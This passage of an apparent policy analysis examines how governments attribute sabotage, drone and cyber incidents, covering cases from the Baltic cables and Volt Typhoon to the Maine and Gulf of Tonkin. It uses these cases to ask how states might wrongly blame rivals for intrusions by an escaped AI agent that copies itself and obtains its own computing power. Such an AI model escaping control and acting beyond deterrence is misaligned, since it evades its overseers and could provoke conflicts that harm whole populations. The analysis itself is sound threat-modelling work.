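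Even a conviction would not show that Russia had ordered the damage, because the court would be judging what three sailors did and intended. The suspicion of Russia depends mainly on the ship's links to the country and the number of cables that have broken in recent years.

### Drones that nobody could confirm

Copenhagen Airport closed for several hours on the night of 22 September 2025 after people reported drones overhead. Police said a "capable" actor was probably responsible. Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen called the sightings there and elsewhere in Denmark the most serious hybrid attacks on the country's infrastructure so far, but did not directly name a culprit. ("Hybrid" attacks are hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage.) Russia denied involvement. Denmark banned civilian drone flights during a European Union summit the following week, and allies sent equipment to detect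 and stop drones.

More reports followed at airports in Germany, Belgium and other countries. In October Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said he suspected that Russia was behind a large part of the drone flights over Germany.

Danish police closed their investigation on 25 June 2026 without a suspect. The Straits Times' *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (2026) quotes Chief Inspector Søren Thomassen as saying that police could neither confirm nor rule out drone activity at the airport. Police confirmed no drones in any of the more than 7,000 incidents reported to them nationwide, according to ABC Color's *La Policía no halla pruebas de que drones provocaran cierre del aeropuerto* (2026). They admitted they had lacked the right equipment, so the lack of confirmed drones is weaker evidence than the number suggests. Thomassen also said police had not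 been clear enough about their doubts in September, when the summit was days away.

A separate military inquiry concluded from technical information and soldiers' observations that drones had flown over Danish military sites several times that autumn. The chief of defence, Michael Hyldgaard, said he had no proof of who sent them but thought "it can be deduced", apparently meaning Russia. He may be right about the military sites, but that wouldn't show that anything flew over the airport.

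### A blackout first taken for an attack

The power failed across Spain and Portugal at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. Within hours Juanma Moreno, the president of Andalusia, said everything pointed to a cyberattack. António Costa, president of the European Council, said there was no sign of one. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, refused to rule anything out. The next day the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, said it had found no intrusion in its control systems, but a judge opened an inquiry into possible computer sabotage.

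False technical explanations spread too. Some news outlets reported that a rare atmospheric phenomenon had caused the blackout and attributed the explanation to the Portuguese grid operator, which denied having given it.

In June 2025 the Spanish government blamed the Iberian blackout on excessive voltage and said it had found no evidence of a cyberattack. A panel of 49 experts appointed by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, reached a similar conclusion in March 2026. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports at least 15 contributing factors. Voltage rose too fast for the Spanish system to control, and power stations disconnected one after another.

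According to Swissinfo's *Una sobretensión y otros factores provocaron el apagón de 2025*, the panel lacked some data and did not discover why about 208 megawatts of wind and solar units had disconnected. During a confrontation with Russia, someone could have used such gaps to argue that hackers had started the failure. In Spain the argument moved to domestic politics instead, and the big electricity companies blamed Red Eléctrica, which denied doing anything wrong. González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, reports that in October 2026 the Spanish competition regulator criticised the operator for poor coordination.

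This case is the closest to the November 2026 outages in the United States, where officials also looked for and found a technical cause. It supports the view that an ordinary investigation can displace an early theory that there was an attack, at least when nobody has accused a particular country.

### Volt Typhoon

On 24 May 2023 Microsoft and the cybersecurity agencies of five countries, including the United States and Britain, said that Chinese state hackers had broken into American critical infrastructure. Microsoft, which called the group Volt Typhoon, attributed it to China without qualification but had only moderate confidence that the hackers were preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. The Chinese foreign ministry called the announcement disinformation.

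China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) gave a longer reply the following April. Its *Volt Typhoon* (2024) argues that the hackers were probably criminals, and that American agencies and companies invented the Chinese connection to win budgets and contracts. CVERC's researchers searched VirusTotal, a public scanning service, for 29 malware samples from the Western reports and found 13. Those 13 were linked to five internet addresses, all of which appeared in a report by the security company ThreatMon on a ransomware gang called Dark Power.

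That link is weak because the five addresses appear to belong to Microsoft and other large companies whose servers ordinary Windows computers contact all the time, so many unrelated programs would show the same connection. ThreatMon itself said that CVERC had mischaracterised changes to its report, according to The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims*. CVERC had a better point when it complained that the Western reports gave technical indicators but did not explain how they led to the Chinese government. Outsiders could use those indicators to search for the intruder but could not check who had sent it.

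The strongest public sign that China was responsible for the Volt Typhoon intrusions came from a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024. Chinese officials there linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. The newspaper described the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", as quoted in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025), but most of the American delegation took them as an admission and a warning. The account comes from unnamed people on the American side, and China has continued to deny the accusation in public.

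China and the United States have continued to accuse each other of hacking. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of attacking the centre that keeps China's official time. In August 2026 the US Justice Department and the FBI said that a company in Nanjing had hacked American government networks, power companies and hospitals for Chinese intelligence. They published more detail than in 2023, including the company's name and its payments from the ministry, according to The Whistler's *US Accuses China-Linked Hackers Of Breaching Federal, Military Networks* (2026). A Chinese spokesman said the statement "lacks evidence" and that Washington had never answered the charge about the time centre, according to Feng's *China rejects US cyber smear* (2026) in the state-run *Global Times*.

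Volt Typhoon has continued to operate despite public blame and American efforts to shut down its tools. In December 2023 the FBI removed the group's malware from hundreds of hijacked American routers. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, describes another set of hijacked devices, which the group changed rapidly and used to get into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. Researchers traced that operation back three years.

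### Who held back

In the five European cases, governments mostly avoided formally blaming a state in the first days, even when they clearly suspected one. NATO, Finland and Denmark described the events as sabotage, outside interference or an attack but did not name a culprit. Individual politicians and parts of the press often went further. Podolyak and Moreno had no investigation to rely on, and both now appear to have been wrong.

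When a Danish prime minister talks about hybrid attacks, most listeners think of Russia, even if she doesn't name it. Because she had made no accusation, she didn't have to defend one, and governments remained free to change their minds. Denmark could close its investigation without withdrawing a charge against Moscow, which would probably have been much more embarrassing.

Washington named China openly, but under easier conditions than a crisis would allow. The agencies had studied the intrusions for some time before speaking publicly, and they needed to warn other potential victims. No port or power grid had visibly failed, so there was less demand for immediate retaliation. A government facing a sudden blackout during a standoff would have more reason to be cautious about assigning blame, but less time to investigate.

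None of these governments used force because of their suspicions. They sent patrols, guarded cables, bought equipment and charged individuals, all of which made some sense whoever was responsible. Their restraint counts against the part of the scenario in which a victim quickly and publicly blames a rival. However, none of these events killed many people, and the damage was limited. Estlink 2 was out of service for about six months, which cost a lot of money but did not leave Finland or Estonia without power.

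### Corrections and denials

Later findings changed the investigations more than they changed people's positions. Russia still says that American and British intelligence were involved in the Nord Stream explosions. Among Ukraine's supporters, the argument has partly moved from who carried out the attack to whether it was justified. According to Newsbomb's Greek report *Nord Stream* (2026), a Polish court refused in October 2025 to extradite a second suspect, and the judge said that such an attack by Ukraine would have been "justified, rational and just".

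Each side mainly used the Danish finding to support its own position. Komsomolskaya Pravda, a Russian tabloid, reported that police had found no evidence of drones and that the accusations against Russia were guesswork. It left out that the police could not rule drones out and that the Danish military had found drones elsewhere. Denmark's justice minister said it had still been right to take the sightings seriously, which is reasonable but also meant the government did not have to reconsider its first reaction.

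Denials had almost no effect. If the German prosecutors are right, Russia was telling the truth when it denied blowing up Nord Stream, but Western governments weren't persuaded until they had evidence from a yacht. Doubting the denial was reasonable, because Russia had a long record of false denials and a guilty government would probably have said the same thing.

American officials believed the remarks in Geneva, although these were vaguer than China's public denials. An admission is better evidence than a denial because an innocent government usually has little reason to admit responsibility. But an admission can still mislead, since a government that wanted to frighten its rival might hint that it was behind an intrusion it knew nothing about.

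### What would be different with an AI

As far as anyone knows, these cases had human culprits or ordinary technical causes, so they show how governments behave under suspicion but not whether they would recognise an AI agent. In the quickest investigations, police had physical evidence outside any rival's control. The *Eagle S* was still nearby, and the *Newnew Polar Bear* had left an anchor on the seabed. The nearest equivalent for an escaped agent might be the developer's records, which could be in the accused country.

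If the agent came from that country, its leaders might deny the intrusion without knowing that one of their own laboratories was responsible, and the denial would later look like a lie. If it came from the victim's own country or an ally, investigators would face a problem like Germany's with Nord Stream, where the evidence pointed away from an enemy and towards a friend. German prosecutors followed that evidence, but the trial began four years after the explosions.

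An AI incident might also end like the one in Copenhagen, with no suspect and no agreement on what happened. Unresolved incidents affect how officials see the next one. When Danish officials explained why they had taken the drones so seriously, they mentioned earlier cyberattacks on European airports and violations of Polish airspace. Some of those events were well documented, but people can also add doubtful ones to the pattern. Suppose ten cables have broken, each with a 30% chance of sabotage. About three were probably cut deliberately, but an official who remembers all ten as Russian attacks will be too confident about the eleventh. A few unexplained break-ins by an AI agent could strengthen the case against a rival in the same way, even if no government formally blamed the rival for any of them.

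## Wars started or widened over misread incidents

No government went to war over the broken cables and suspected drones in Europe. Some earlier governments did fight after an incident that they or their public had misread. These cases involve different failures, although writers often group them together. In Havana in 1898 and in the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, investigators and analysts probably made honest errors. In May 1967 Egypt received a false report from a friendly government. Japanese officers in 1931 and the German leadership in 1939 staged attacks on their own side, so they already knew who was responsible and would have learned nothing from better forensics.

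### The battleship Maine

The American battleship Maine exploded in Havana harbour, in Spanish-ruled Cuba, on 15 February 1898. *Destruction of the Maine (1898)* (Fisher, 2009) puts the death toll at 266. Most Americans did not demand war at once, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Introductory Essay*. Spanish officials had shown concern for the victims, and the US Navy's leading explosives expert, Philip Alger, thought a coal fire had spread to the ammunition.

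On 21 March 1898 a US naval board concluded that a mine under the hull of the USS Maine had caused the explosion. RealClearHistory (2019) quotes the board's admission that it was "unable to obtain evidence fixing the responsibility" on anyone. Many Americans blamed Spain anyway, although Spain had little to gain from bringing the United States into its war with Cuban rebels, and the rebels had a better motive.

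Later inquiries disagreed about the mine. A second board examined the wreck in 1911, found hull plates bent inward, and also blamed a mine, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battleship Maine*. In 1976 Admiral Hyman Rickover published a study in which two specialists found that the damage did not fit an external explosion, and he blamed burning coal. That is now the usual view, but the Command's *Remember the Maine! To Hell with Spain!* mentions computer analysis suggesting that even a fairly small external charge could have set off the ammunition. The 1898 board was probably wrong about the mine, and even if it was right, nobody has shown that Spain laid one.

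The war began about nine weeks after the explosion, and the ship was only one of the reasons for it. Cubans had been fighting for independence since 1895, and Spain had forced rural people into camps where very many died. Gravlin points out in *Maine, Sinking of the USS* that President William McKinley kept trying to avoid war after the board reported. When he finally asked Congress for authority to use force, he cited the explosion as proof that Spain could not keep a visiting ship safe in its own harbour. That argument did not depend on who had laid the mine. A government could similarly blame a rival for any AI agent that escaped from one of the rival's laboratories.

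### The second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin

On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the Maddox, an American destroyer gathering intelligence off their coast. South Vietnamese commandos had been raiding the same coast under an American programme, and the North Vietnamese apparently connected the Maddox with the raids. On the night of 4 August the Maddox and a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, reported another attack. In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a classified history for the National Security Agency (NSA), Hanyok concluded that no second attack took place.

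The error began with an intercepted message that told three North Vietnamese boats to prepare for "military operations", a phrase that in Vietnamese can also mean a movement or voyage. The message named no target, and one of the three boats had been damaged on 2 August and was waiting for a tow. An American listening post nevertheless warned that the boats were going to attack the destroyers. John Herrick, the captain in charge of the patrol, did not know that the warning was the listening post's interpretation.

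His crews were therefore expecting an attack when unsteady shapes appeared on their radar. The Turner Joy fired more than 300 rounds. As the ships turned sharply to avoid torpedoes, sonar operators mistook the noise of the ships' own propellers, reflected off the rudders, for more torpedoes. The crews counted over two dozen torpedoes in all. Pilots overhead, who could see the destroyers' wakes clearly, saw no boats.

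Herrick reported his doubts within about an hour and suggested a search for wreckage in the morning. President Lyndon Johnson approved air strikes without waiting for the search, by two in the afternoon, Washington time, less than three hours after the shooting stopped. The evidence that most impressed his officials, an NSA translation of what looked like a North Vietnamese battle report, came out 33 minutes later. Just before five o'clock, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the military chiefs listed five reasons to believe the attack had happened. Two came from that translation, which seems to have combined two unrelated messages. The first aircraft took off about 11 hours after the supposed battle ended.

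Hanyok also found that NSA staff later selected evidence to show that the attack had happened. Their official chronology used six of the 59 relevant intelligence reports. He found no plot and no sign of political pressure, and thought the staff sincerely believed in the attack and explained away whatever contradicted it. NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), a reply by the agency's policy director, calls his case that no attack occurred convincing but disputes other parts of the study. An honest error can thus lead people to present evidence dishonestly while still believing their conclusion.

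Johnson's government had other reasons to act. In June, an official had drafted a resolution letting the president use force in Southeast Asia, and Johnson faced an election opponent who wanted a tougher policy. Congress passed the resolution on 7 August, with two senators opposed. In a 2005 interview reprinted in Açık Radyo's *Vietnam Study, Casting Doubts, Remains Secret*, McNamara denied that Johnson had wanted war and said the administration had thought North Vietnam was escalating.

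In a very similar incident on 18 September, two other American destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five boats. Planners prepared another strike, but this time the military chiefs ordered a search, which found no debris or oil, and Johnson did not retaliate. The search may have been the reason, but he also had less use for an attack than in August because he already had his resolution.

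### The Soviet warning to Egypt

On 13 May 1967, Egyptian diplomats in Moscow reported a warning from the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vladimir Semenov. According to *May 1967* (2017), a blog post by the editor of the *Middle East Journal*, Semenov said that Israel had built up forces on the Syrian border and would probably attack between 17 and 21 May. There was no build-up, and Egypt's chief of staff found no sign of one when he flew to Syria the next day.

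By then Egypt had started moving troops into the Sinai desert, and it continued to do so. It told United Nations peacekeepers to leave, then closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israel attacked on 5 June, 23 days after the warning. Israel's leaders were responding to what Egypt had done after receiving the false report. They had not believed the report themselves, since they knew where their own army was.

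Tension had been rising for months before the warning. Palestinian fighters were raiding Israel from Syria, Israel had shot down six Syrian aircraft in April, and other Arab governments mocked President Gamal Abdel Nasser for sheltering behind the peacekeepers. Once he had publicly come to Syria's defence, withdrawing would have been humiliating. But the head of Israeli military intelligence had thought that Egypt was unlikely to want war before 1970, with much of its army in Yemen. This suggests that the false report affected at least the timing of the war.

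Historians disagree about why Moscow sent it. Ginor's *How The USSR Planned To Destroy Israel in 1967* (2003) argues that it was disinformation meant to provoke an Israeli attack that would justify Soviet intervention. *The Soviet Union and the June 1967 Six Day War* (Stanford University Press) rejects this and argues that Moscow did not intend to start a war. Elbahtimy's *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War in the Middle East?* uses Egyptian sources that suggest the war took Moscow by surprise, in which case this was a catalytic conflict that Moscow triggered without wanting it.

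### Staged attacks at Mukden and Gleiwitz

On the night of 18 September 1931, officers of the Japanese army in Manchuria set off a small bomb beside a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, now Shenyang. The blast did so little damage that a train apparently passed over the spot soon afterwards. The officers blamed Chinese soldiers, attacked their barracks the same night and held the city by morning. Within about five months the army had occupied most of Manchuria. The officers wanted the territory and feared that a stronger China would push Japan out. The government in Tokyo had not authorised the attack, but it failed to stop the army.

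The German operation at Gleiwitz was more centralised. On the evening of 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Poles seized a German radio station near the border and broadcast a short message in Polish. They left behind the body of Franciszek Honiok, a local man whom the police had arrested the day before. Germany invaded Poland before dawn the next day. Adolf Hitler had told his generals on 22 August that he would supply a propaganda reason for the war and that it need not be believable. He had signed the order to invade before the raid.

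Planted evidence in a cyberattack usually has to deceive the victim, but at Mukden and Gleiwitz the supposed victims planted the evidence themselves to deceive others. Investigators could still do some good by exposing the forgery. In 1932 a League of Nations commission rejected Japan's claim of self-defence, and most other countries refused to recognise the state that Japan set up in Manchuria. But Japan left the League and kept the territory until 1945. A government looking for an excuse could use an AI agent's break-in without forging anything, and would have little interest in learning where the agent came from.

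### The Dogger Bank incident

In October 1904, during its war with Japan, Russia sent a fleet from the Baltic to the Pacific. Near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, its crews fired on British fishing boats that they mistook for Japanese torpedo boats. Britain was Japan's ally, and many British newspapers published furious articles about the attack.

*Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State* (Choate, 1905) encloses an international commission's report on how the mistake happened. Russian agents had sent many warnings of torpedo attacks, which Admiral Zinovy Rozhestvensky could not check. On the evening of 21 October the Kamchatka, a transport ship that had fallen behind with engine trouble, fired on a Swedish vessel and other ships. It then radioed that torpedo boats were attacking it "on all sides". Rozhestvensky estimated that these boats could catch up with him at about one in the morning.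 At around that time his officers saw a green rocket, which was the fishing fleet's routine signal for trawling, and then a vessel without visible lights.

The Russians fired for ten to twelve minutes. They killed two fishermen, wounded six, sank one boat and hit one of their own cruisers. Another Russian admiral had passed the same fleet not long before, turned a searchlight on the nearest vessels, recognized them as fishing boats, and sailed on.

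Russia expressed regret, promised compensation, and within about a week agreed with Britain to hold an inquiry. France, Russia's ally, had recently settled its own disputes with Britain and proposed using a procedure from the Hague Convention of 1899. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*, the commission consisted of admirals from the British, Russian, American, French and Austrian navies. Britain and Russia asked it to establish the facts and assign responsibility.

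The commission reported on 26 February 1905. A majority found that there had been no torpedo boats nearby, that opening fire was unjustified, and that Rozhestvensky was responsible. The Russian member still believed that hostile vessels had approached. The commission ended by stating that its findings did not discredit the admiral's military ability or humanity, which made the report easier for Russia to accept. Russia paid Britain about $300,000.

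The commissioners had an easier question than investigators of an AI break-in would have, because everyone knew whose ships had fired. The dispute was about what the officers had seen and whether they had acted reasonably. Russia could admit a mistake without admitting that it had meant to attack Britain. It was also already losing one war and was in a poor position to fight another. The immediate danger had passed by the time the admirals met, so the promise of an inquiry probably did more to prevent a war than the findings did.

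### Other incidents that did not lead to war

On 15 November 2022, during a heavy Russian bombardment of Ukraine, a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the border. The Associated Press, citing an American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, but later withdrew the story. President Zelensky also blamed Russia. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members promise to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all.

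Poland put some of its forces on higher alert but waited for evidence. Within hours President Joe Biden said the missile's path made a launch from Russia unlikely. The next day Poland's president and NATO's secretary general said it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile that had gone astray. They had radar data and wreckage to examine. They also had good reason to welcome this explanation, because it spared them a confrontation with Russia. A government that wants to avoid war may accept an innocent explanation too easily, but here the evidence supported it.

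Misreading a rival's intentions does not always lead to war, even when people die. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Washington blamed an outdated map, but many people in China never believed that explanation. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval, and several of President John F. Kennedy's advisers assumed that Moscow had ordered it. CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024) cites Kennedy's decision not to retaliate as an example of leaders holding back when the stakes are high.

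| Incident | Time before force | Time before good evidence of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | About nine weeks | 78 years, and some doubt remains |
| Gulf of Tonkin, 4 August | About 11 hours | About an hour to the first serious doubts; 41 years to the release of the NSA study |
| Soviet warning to Egypt | 23 days | About a day, in private |
| Mukden | The same night | The planners knew at once; a year to the League's report |
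| Gleiwitz | Less than half a day | The planners knew at once; about six years to testimony at Nuremberg |
| Dogger Bank | No retaliation | Four months |
| Przewodów | No retaliation | About a day |

Governments sometimes had reason to doubt a false report before anyone used force, but went ahead anyway. Egypt learned within about a day that the warning was wrong, and Johnson's officials knew of Herrick's doubts. Faster investigation would help most where leaders are willing to wait for the result and can still change course.

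### Whether wars start by accident

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey examined the wars of about three centuries in *The Causes of War* (1973) and concluded that none was accidental. In his view, leaders fight when they expect, usually too optimistically, to gain more by war than by peace, and an incident gives them an occasion. *The Paradoxes of War*, Lehmann's review of the book's 2025 edition, shows that Blainey has kept this conclusion.

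In *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, Pottinger and Turpin (2024) apply the argument to Taiwan. They argue that if war followed a collision between American and Chinese aircraft, it would be because Beijing had decided the time was right, and a hotline would not prevent it. They point out that neither the Belgrade bombing nor a fatal mid-air collision in 2001 brought the two countries near war. The historian Hal Brands, drawing on work by Marc Trachtenberg, similarly argues that countries tend to avoid war when neither really wants it. He notes that Egypt's leaders knew in 1967 that their actions could lead to war.

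Gleiwitz fits Blainey's view that wars are not accidents, since a leader who has decided on war can stage an incident. The argument is weaker when leaders are undecided. A government that bombs a rival because it wrongly believes the rival attacked first has started a war deliberately, but the war might never have happened if the government had known the truth.

Richard Ned Lebow's *Why Nations Still Fight* (2025) is probably the best reply to Blainey. Lebow argues that underlying hostility often does not lead to force without a catalyst, and that the catalyst can be a cause in its own right, as the assassinations at Sarajevo were in 1914. He also finds serious miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of the significant uses of force between states since 1945. That figure covers any serious misjudgement, including the belief that an invasion would be quick and easy, so it does not measure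 how often governments misread an incident. Lebow adds that leaders often had the information they needed and ignored it, as Egypt's did in 1967.

How much a triggering incident matters depends partly on how long the hostility lasts. As an invented example, suppose two rivals would fight only if an incident set them off, and the chance of such an incident is 20% each month. In a two-month crisis, the chance of war is 36%. If stray AI agents raised the monthly chance to 40%, the chance of war would be 64%. In a two-year crisis, war would be almost certain in either case, and the agents would mainly affect when it began. Blainey could therefore be right about long rivalries even if extra incidents made short crises much more dangerous.

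Some analysts think this danger is serious now. StratNews Global's *The Greatest Danger in the Taiwan Strait* summarises an article by Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University, who thinks a "war of chance" is the most likely way for China, Taiwan and the United States to end up fighting. He argues that deterrence can discourage a planned invasion but cannot remove the risk of miscalculation. This is a forecast, and the historical record cannot show whether it is right.

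The cases show that a false belief can contribute to war when other pressures are strong, and that governments can respond to a deadly mistake without going to war. They cannot show how often either happens, because the record is as selective as the records of AI break-ins and false flags. Historians study the Maine because a war followed, and governments have little reason to publish misread incidents that did not lead to conflict. When a Senate committee asked the NSA about the Gulf of Tonkin in 1975, the agency released parts of its chronology for August 1964 but withheld its September chronology, which covered an incident in which the destroyers had fired at nothing and no strike followed.

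## Whether a wrongly blamed intrusion would lead to retaliation

A government that blames the wrong state for an intrusion still has to decide whether to retaliate. Suppose retaliation brings a benefit B if the accused state is guilty and a harm C if it is innocent, while doing nothing has a value of zero. If p is the probability of guilt, retaliation does more good than harm on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or when p is greater than C/(B + C). If the harm from retaliating against an innocent state is three times the benefit of retaliating against a guilty one, the government should be more than 75% sure before it retaliates.

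In the earlier worked example, the analysts' estimate of the rival's guilt was 52% in calm conditions, which is below that threshold. In a crisis, their estimate would exceed it by less than half a percentage point. Leaving an uncontrolled AI off the list of suspects raised the crisis estimate to 89%. That omission alone would change the decision whenever the harm from a mistaken strike is between about 3.1 and 7.9 times the benefit of a correct one.

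Passing the threshold narrowly is a poor reason to strike at once. In the crisis example, an immediate strike is worth only about 0.015B on average. If another week of investigation would settle who was responsible, the government could wait and then strike only if the rival was guilty, which would be worth about 0.75B on average. Waiting is better unless the delay would do harm equal to nearly three-quarters of B. A government that expects an invasion within days might think the harm would be that large.

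Doing nothing can also cause harm, because voters may see weakness and the rival may expect to get away with more. If N is the harm from inaction, the threshold falls to (C − N)/(B + C). When C is three times B and N equals B, the threshold is 50%, which the analysts' confidence would exceed even in calm conditions.

The threshold also depends on the kind of response. Expelling diplomats or hacking a ministry does less damage than an air strike if the accusation is wrong. If the harm from a mistaken response is half the benefit of a correct one, the government needs to be only 33% sure. A government is therefore much more likely to retaliate mildly against the wrong state than to launch an air strike against it.

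### How suspicion of one state shelters others

The probability of guilt, treated as fixed so far, depends on how often each suspect attacks, and suspects may attack more if they expect somebody else to get the blame. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this with several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker has an opportunity to attack at a time. The defender doesn't see who attacked. It sees only a signal, which stands for everything it knows about the incident, such as the systems affected and the language of the code. If the signal is business as usual, the defender never retaliates. After any other signal, it retaliates against a suspect if it is sure enough of that suspect's guilt, by the same rule as above.

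The defender can miss an attack, see an attack when there was none, or blame the wrong attacker. Each potential attacker compares its gain from attacking with the increase in its risk of retaliation. To calculate that increase, it multiplies how much likelier an attack would make each signal by the chance of retaliation after that signal, then adds up the results. A state that expects retaliation whether or not it attacks therefore has little reason to hold back.

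In this model, suspicion is divided among the suspects. If Iran starts attacking more often, the next attack is more likely to be Iranian and less likely to be North Korean. North Korea then runs less risk of retaliation and attacks more often too. The process settles at a single outcome because blame depends on each suspect's share of the attacks, so if every suspect attacked twice as often, none would become less suspect.

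Better detection can make this worse. In one of the paper's examples, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers, and Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look like Saudi attacks.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli attacks that Iran detects | Two-thirds | All |
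| Detected Israeli attacks that look Saudi | None | One-third |
| Chance that Israel attacks when it can | 80% | 100% |
| Chance that Saudi Arabia attacks when it can | 50% | 100% |
| When Iran retaliates | After every attack it detects | Never |

Before the change, an attack that looked Saudi was certain to be Saudi. Afterwards, if nobody changed their behaviour, such an attack would be Saudi only 38% of the time. Iran therefore stops retaliating after Saudi-looking attacks, and Saudi Arabia then attacks whenever it can. Some of its attacks look Israeli, so the chance that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli falls from 76% to 62%. Iran stops retaliating after those too, and Israel then attacks whenever it can.

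Stronger proof can also encourage attacks. In another example from the paper, the United States learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but finds it in just a quarter of North Korean attacks. Incidents without the code then look more like false alarms, so the United States retaliates less often after them, and North Korea's chance of attacking rises from 25% to 33%.

In this model, some improvements always help, including fewer false alarms, but detecting an attack without identifying the attacker can be worse than missing it. Baliga and colleagues apply this second point to Solar Sunrise, the 1998 intrusions by teenagers that officials suspected Iraq of ordering. If the United States can't tell hobbyists from Iraq, it may hesitate to respond when Iraq does attack. The United States did not hold back entirely in 1998, since by their account it sent a strike team to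 Abu Dhabi.

Governments have often not retaliated when they were unsure who was responsible for an attack. In the early 2000s, hackers stole designs for army helicopters and a NASA Mars orbiter from American networks in a campaign officials called Titan Rain. Investigators traced it to computers in China, but somebody else could have been using them. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes the lack of American retaliation to this uncertainty.

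In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky argue against retaliating forcefully against China and Russia after every attack. They warn that this would tempt other states to attack, would risk punishing the wrong party and might escalate into a catastrophic conflict. The warning about escalation goes beyond their model, in which the accused state never retaliates.

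### Reasons to tolerate an attack

A victim may keep quiet even when it knows who attacked. When Israel bombed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria did not at first acknowledge the bombing, let alone blame Israel. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) explains such cases with a "blame game" between one attacker and one victim. The attacker is vulnerable to blame if the victim can hurt it by responding. A victim that blames a vulnerable attacker gains g. If it blames one it can't hurt, it looks weak or invites further harm, and loses C. A victim that keeps quiet loses n, for example because the public is angry.

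A victim that can't tell which kind of attacker it faces should assign blame when the chance that the attacker is vulnerable is greater than (C − n)/(g + C). This threshold has the same form as the one for retaliation, but it depends on the attacker's vulnerability rather than the victim's confidence in its guilt. A government could be certain that a rival was guilty and still keep quiet because it had no useful way to respond. It could also be tempted to blame a state that it only weakly suspected but could easily punish, since the formula includes no separate penalty for accusing the innocent.

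The game also covers accidents and third parties. A victim that wrongly believes its rival attacked may blame it. The two then switch roles, and the rival has to decide how to respond to what it sees as an unprovoked attack. Edwards and colleagues find that a third party or an accident can end a peaceful relationship if the conditions for blame hold and the accused state then finds it worthwhile to attack. They also find that very unequal skill at attribution can increase the risk of conflict, because a state that expects to be an easy victim may attack first.

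### When the real attacker cannot be deterred

In the blame game, an attacker that isn't vulnerable always attacks, and an uncontrolled AI agent would probably behave much the same way. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that deterrence requires an opponent that notices threats, weighs consequences and changes its behaviour. Sanctions, lawsuits or even armed force may not deter an AI system that can copy itself and obtain its own computing power. They consider this scenario unlikely in the near term. Threats can still influence the companies that build such systems, so a government could deter the carelessness that might let an agent escape, even if it couldn't deter the agent itself.

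A stray agent would also make states harder to deter. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, this holds whether the agent is treated as an extra attacker that attacks whenever it can, which makes every state a little less suspect, or as a source of false alarms, since the defender sees an attack that no state made. A fast and reliable way to recognise stray agents would therefore protect innocent states and make guilty ones easier to identify.

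Punishing a state for an attack by somebody else can work if that state controls the attacker. In 2008, after the militant group Islamic Jihad fired rockets from Gaza, Israel warned Hamas, which governed the territory, that it would hold Hamas responsible for any attack from there. Edwards and colleagues note that Hamas usually restrained the group. A state wrongly accused of directing an AI agent has no control over the agent and may not know that it exists, so the intrusions would continue after the first round of retaliation. The victim might conclude that its response had been too weak, and the accused state would have no way to show that it was complying.

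### The record of restraint

Cyberattacks have seldom led to armed force. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11* (2014), Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness counted 110 cyber incidents and 45 wider disputes between rival states. Only 20 of the 126 pairs of active rivals had any cyber conflict in those years, and it was mostly mild. Their data include only operations that became public. Some of the missing ones may have been serious, but a victim could hardly have retaliated for an operation it never noticed.

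In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023) and earlier work, Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan explain why cyberattacks rarely lead to escalation. A useful cyberattack usually needs months of preparation and access to a particular network, so a government that wants to retaliate immediately may have nothing ready. The effects are uncertain and often limited, and using a secret method may reveal it. Most cyberattacks also do too little damage to make a military response seem worthwhile. Leaders sometimes choose a cyberattack to avoid something worse. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Donald Trump called off an air strike, and American forces reportedly attacked Iranian computer systems instead.

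A lack of ready options may have been one reason for restraint, but AI is likely to give governments more options in future. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network in a median of about 15 hours, so a government with such a model might no longer need months to prepare a response. Military networks are harder targets, though, and finding the right system to disrupt may still take time.

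The response to NotPetya, the Russian malware of June 2017, was restrained despite serious damage. The malware spread from Ukraine to companies such as the shipping firm Maersk, and the White House later put the total damage at about $10 billion. Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia in February 2018, and Washington announced sanctions the following month, but nobody used force. Both governments were very confident that Russia was responsible, so doubt about attribution can't explain the mild response. If a stray AI agent did similar damage, it might well lead to sanctions against the accused state rather than military strikes.

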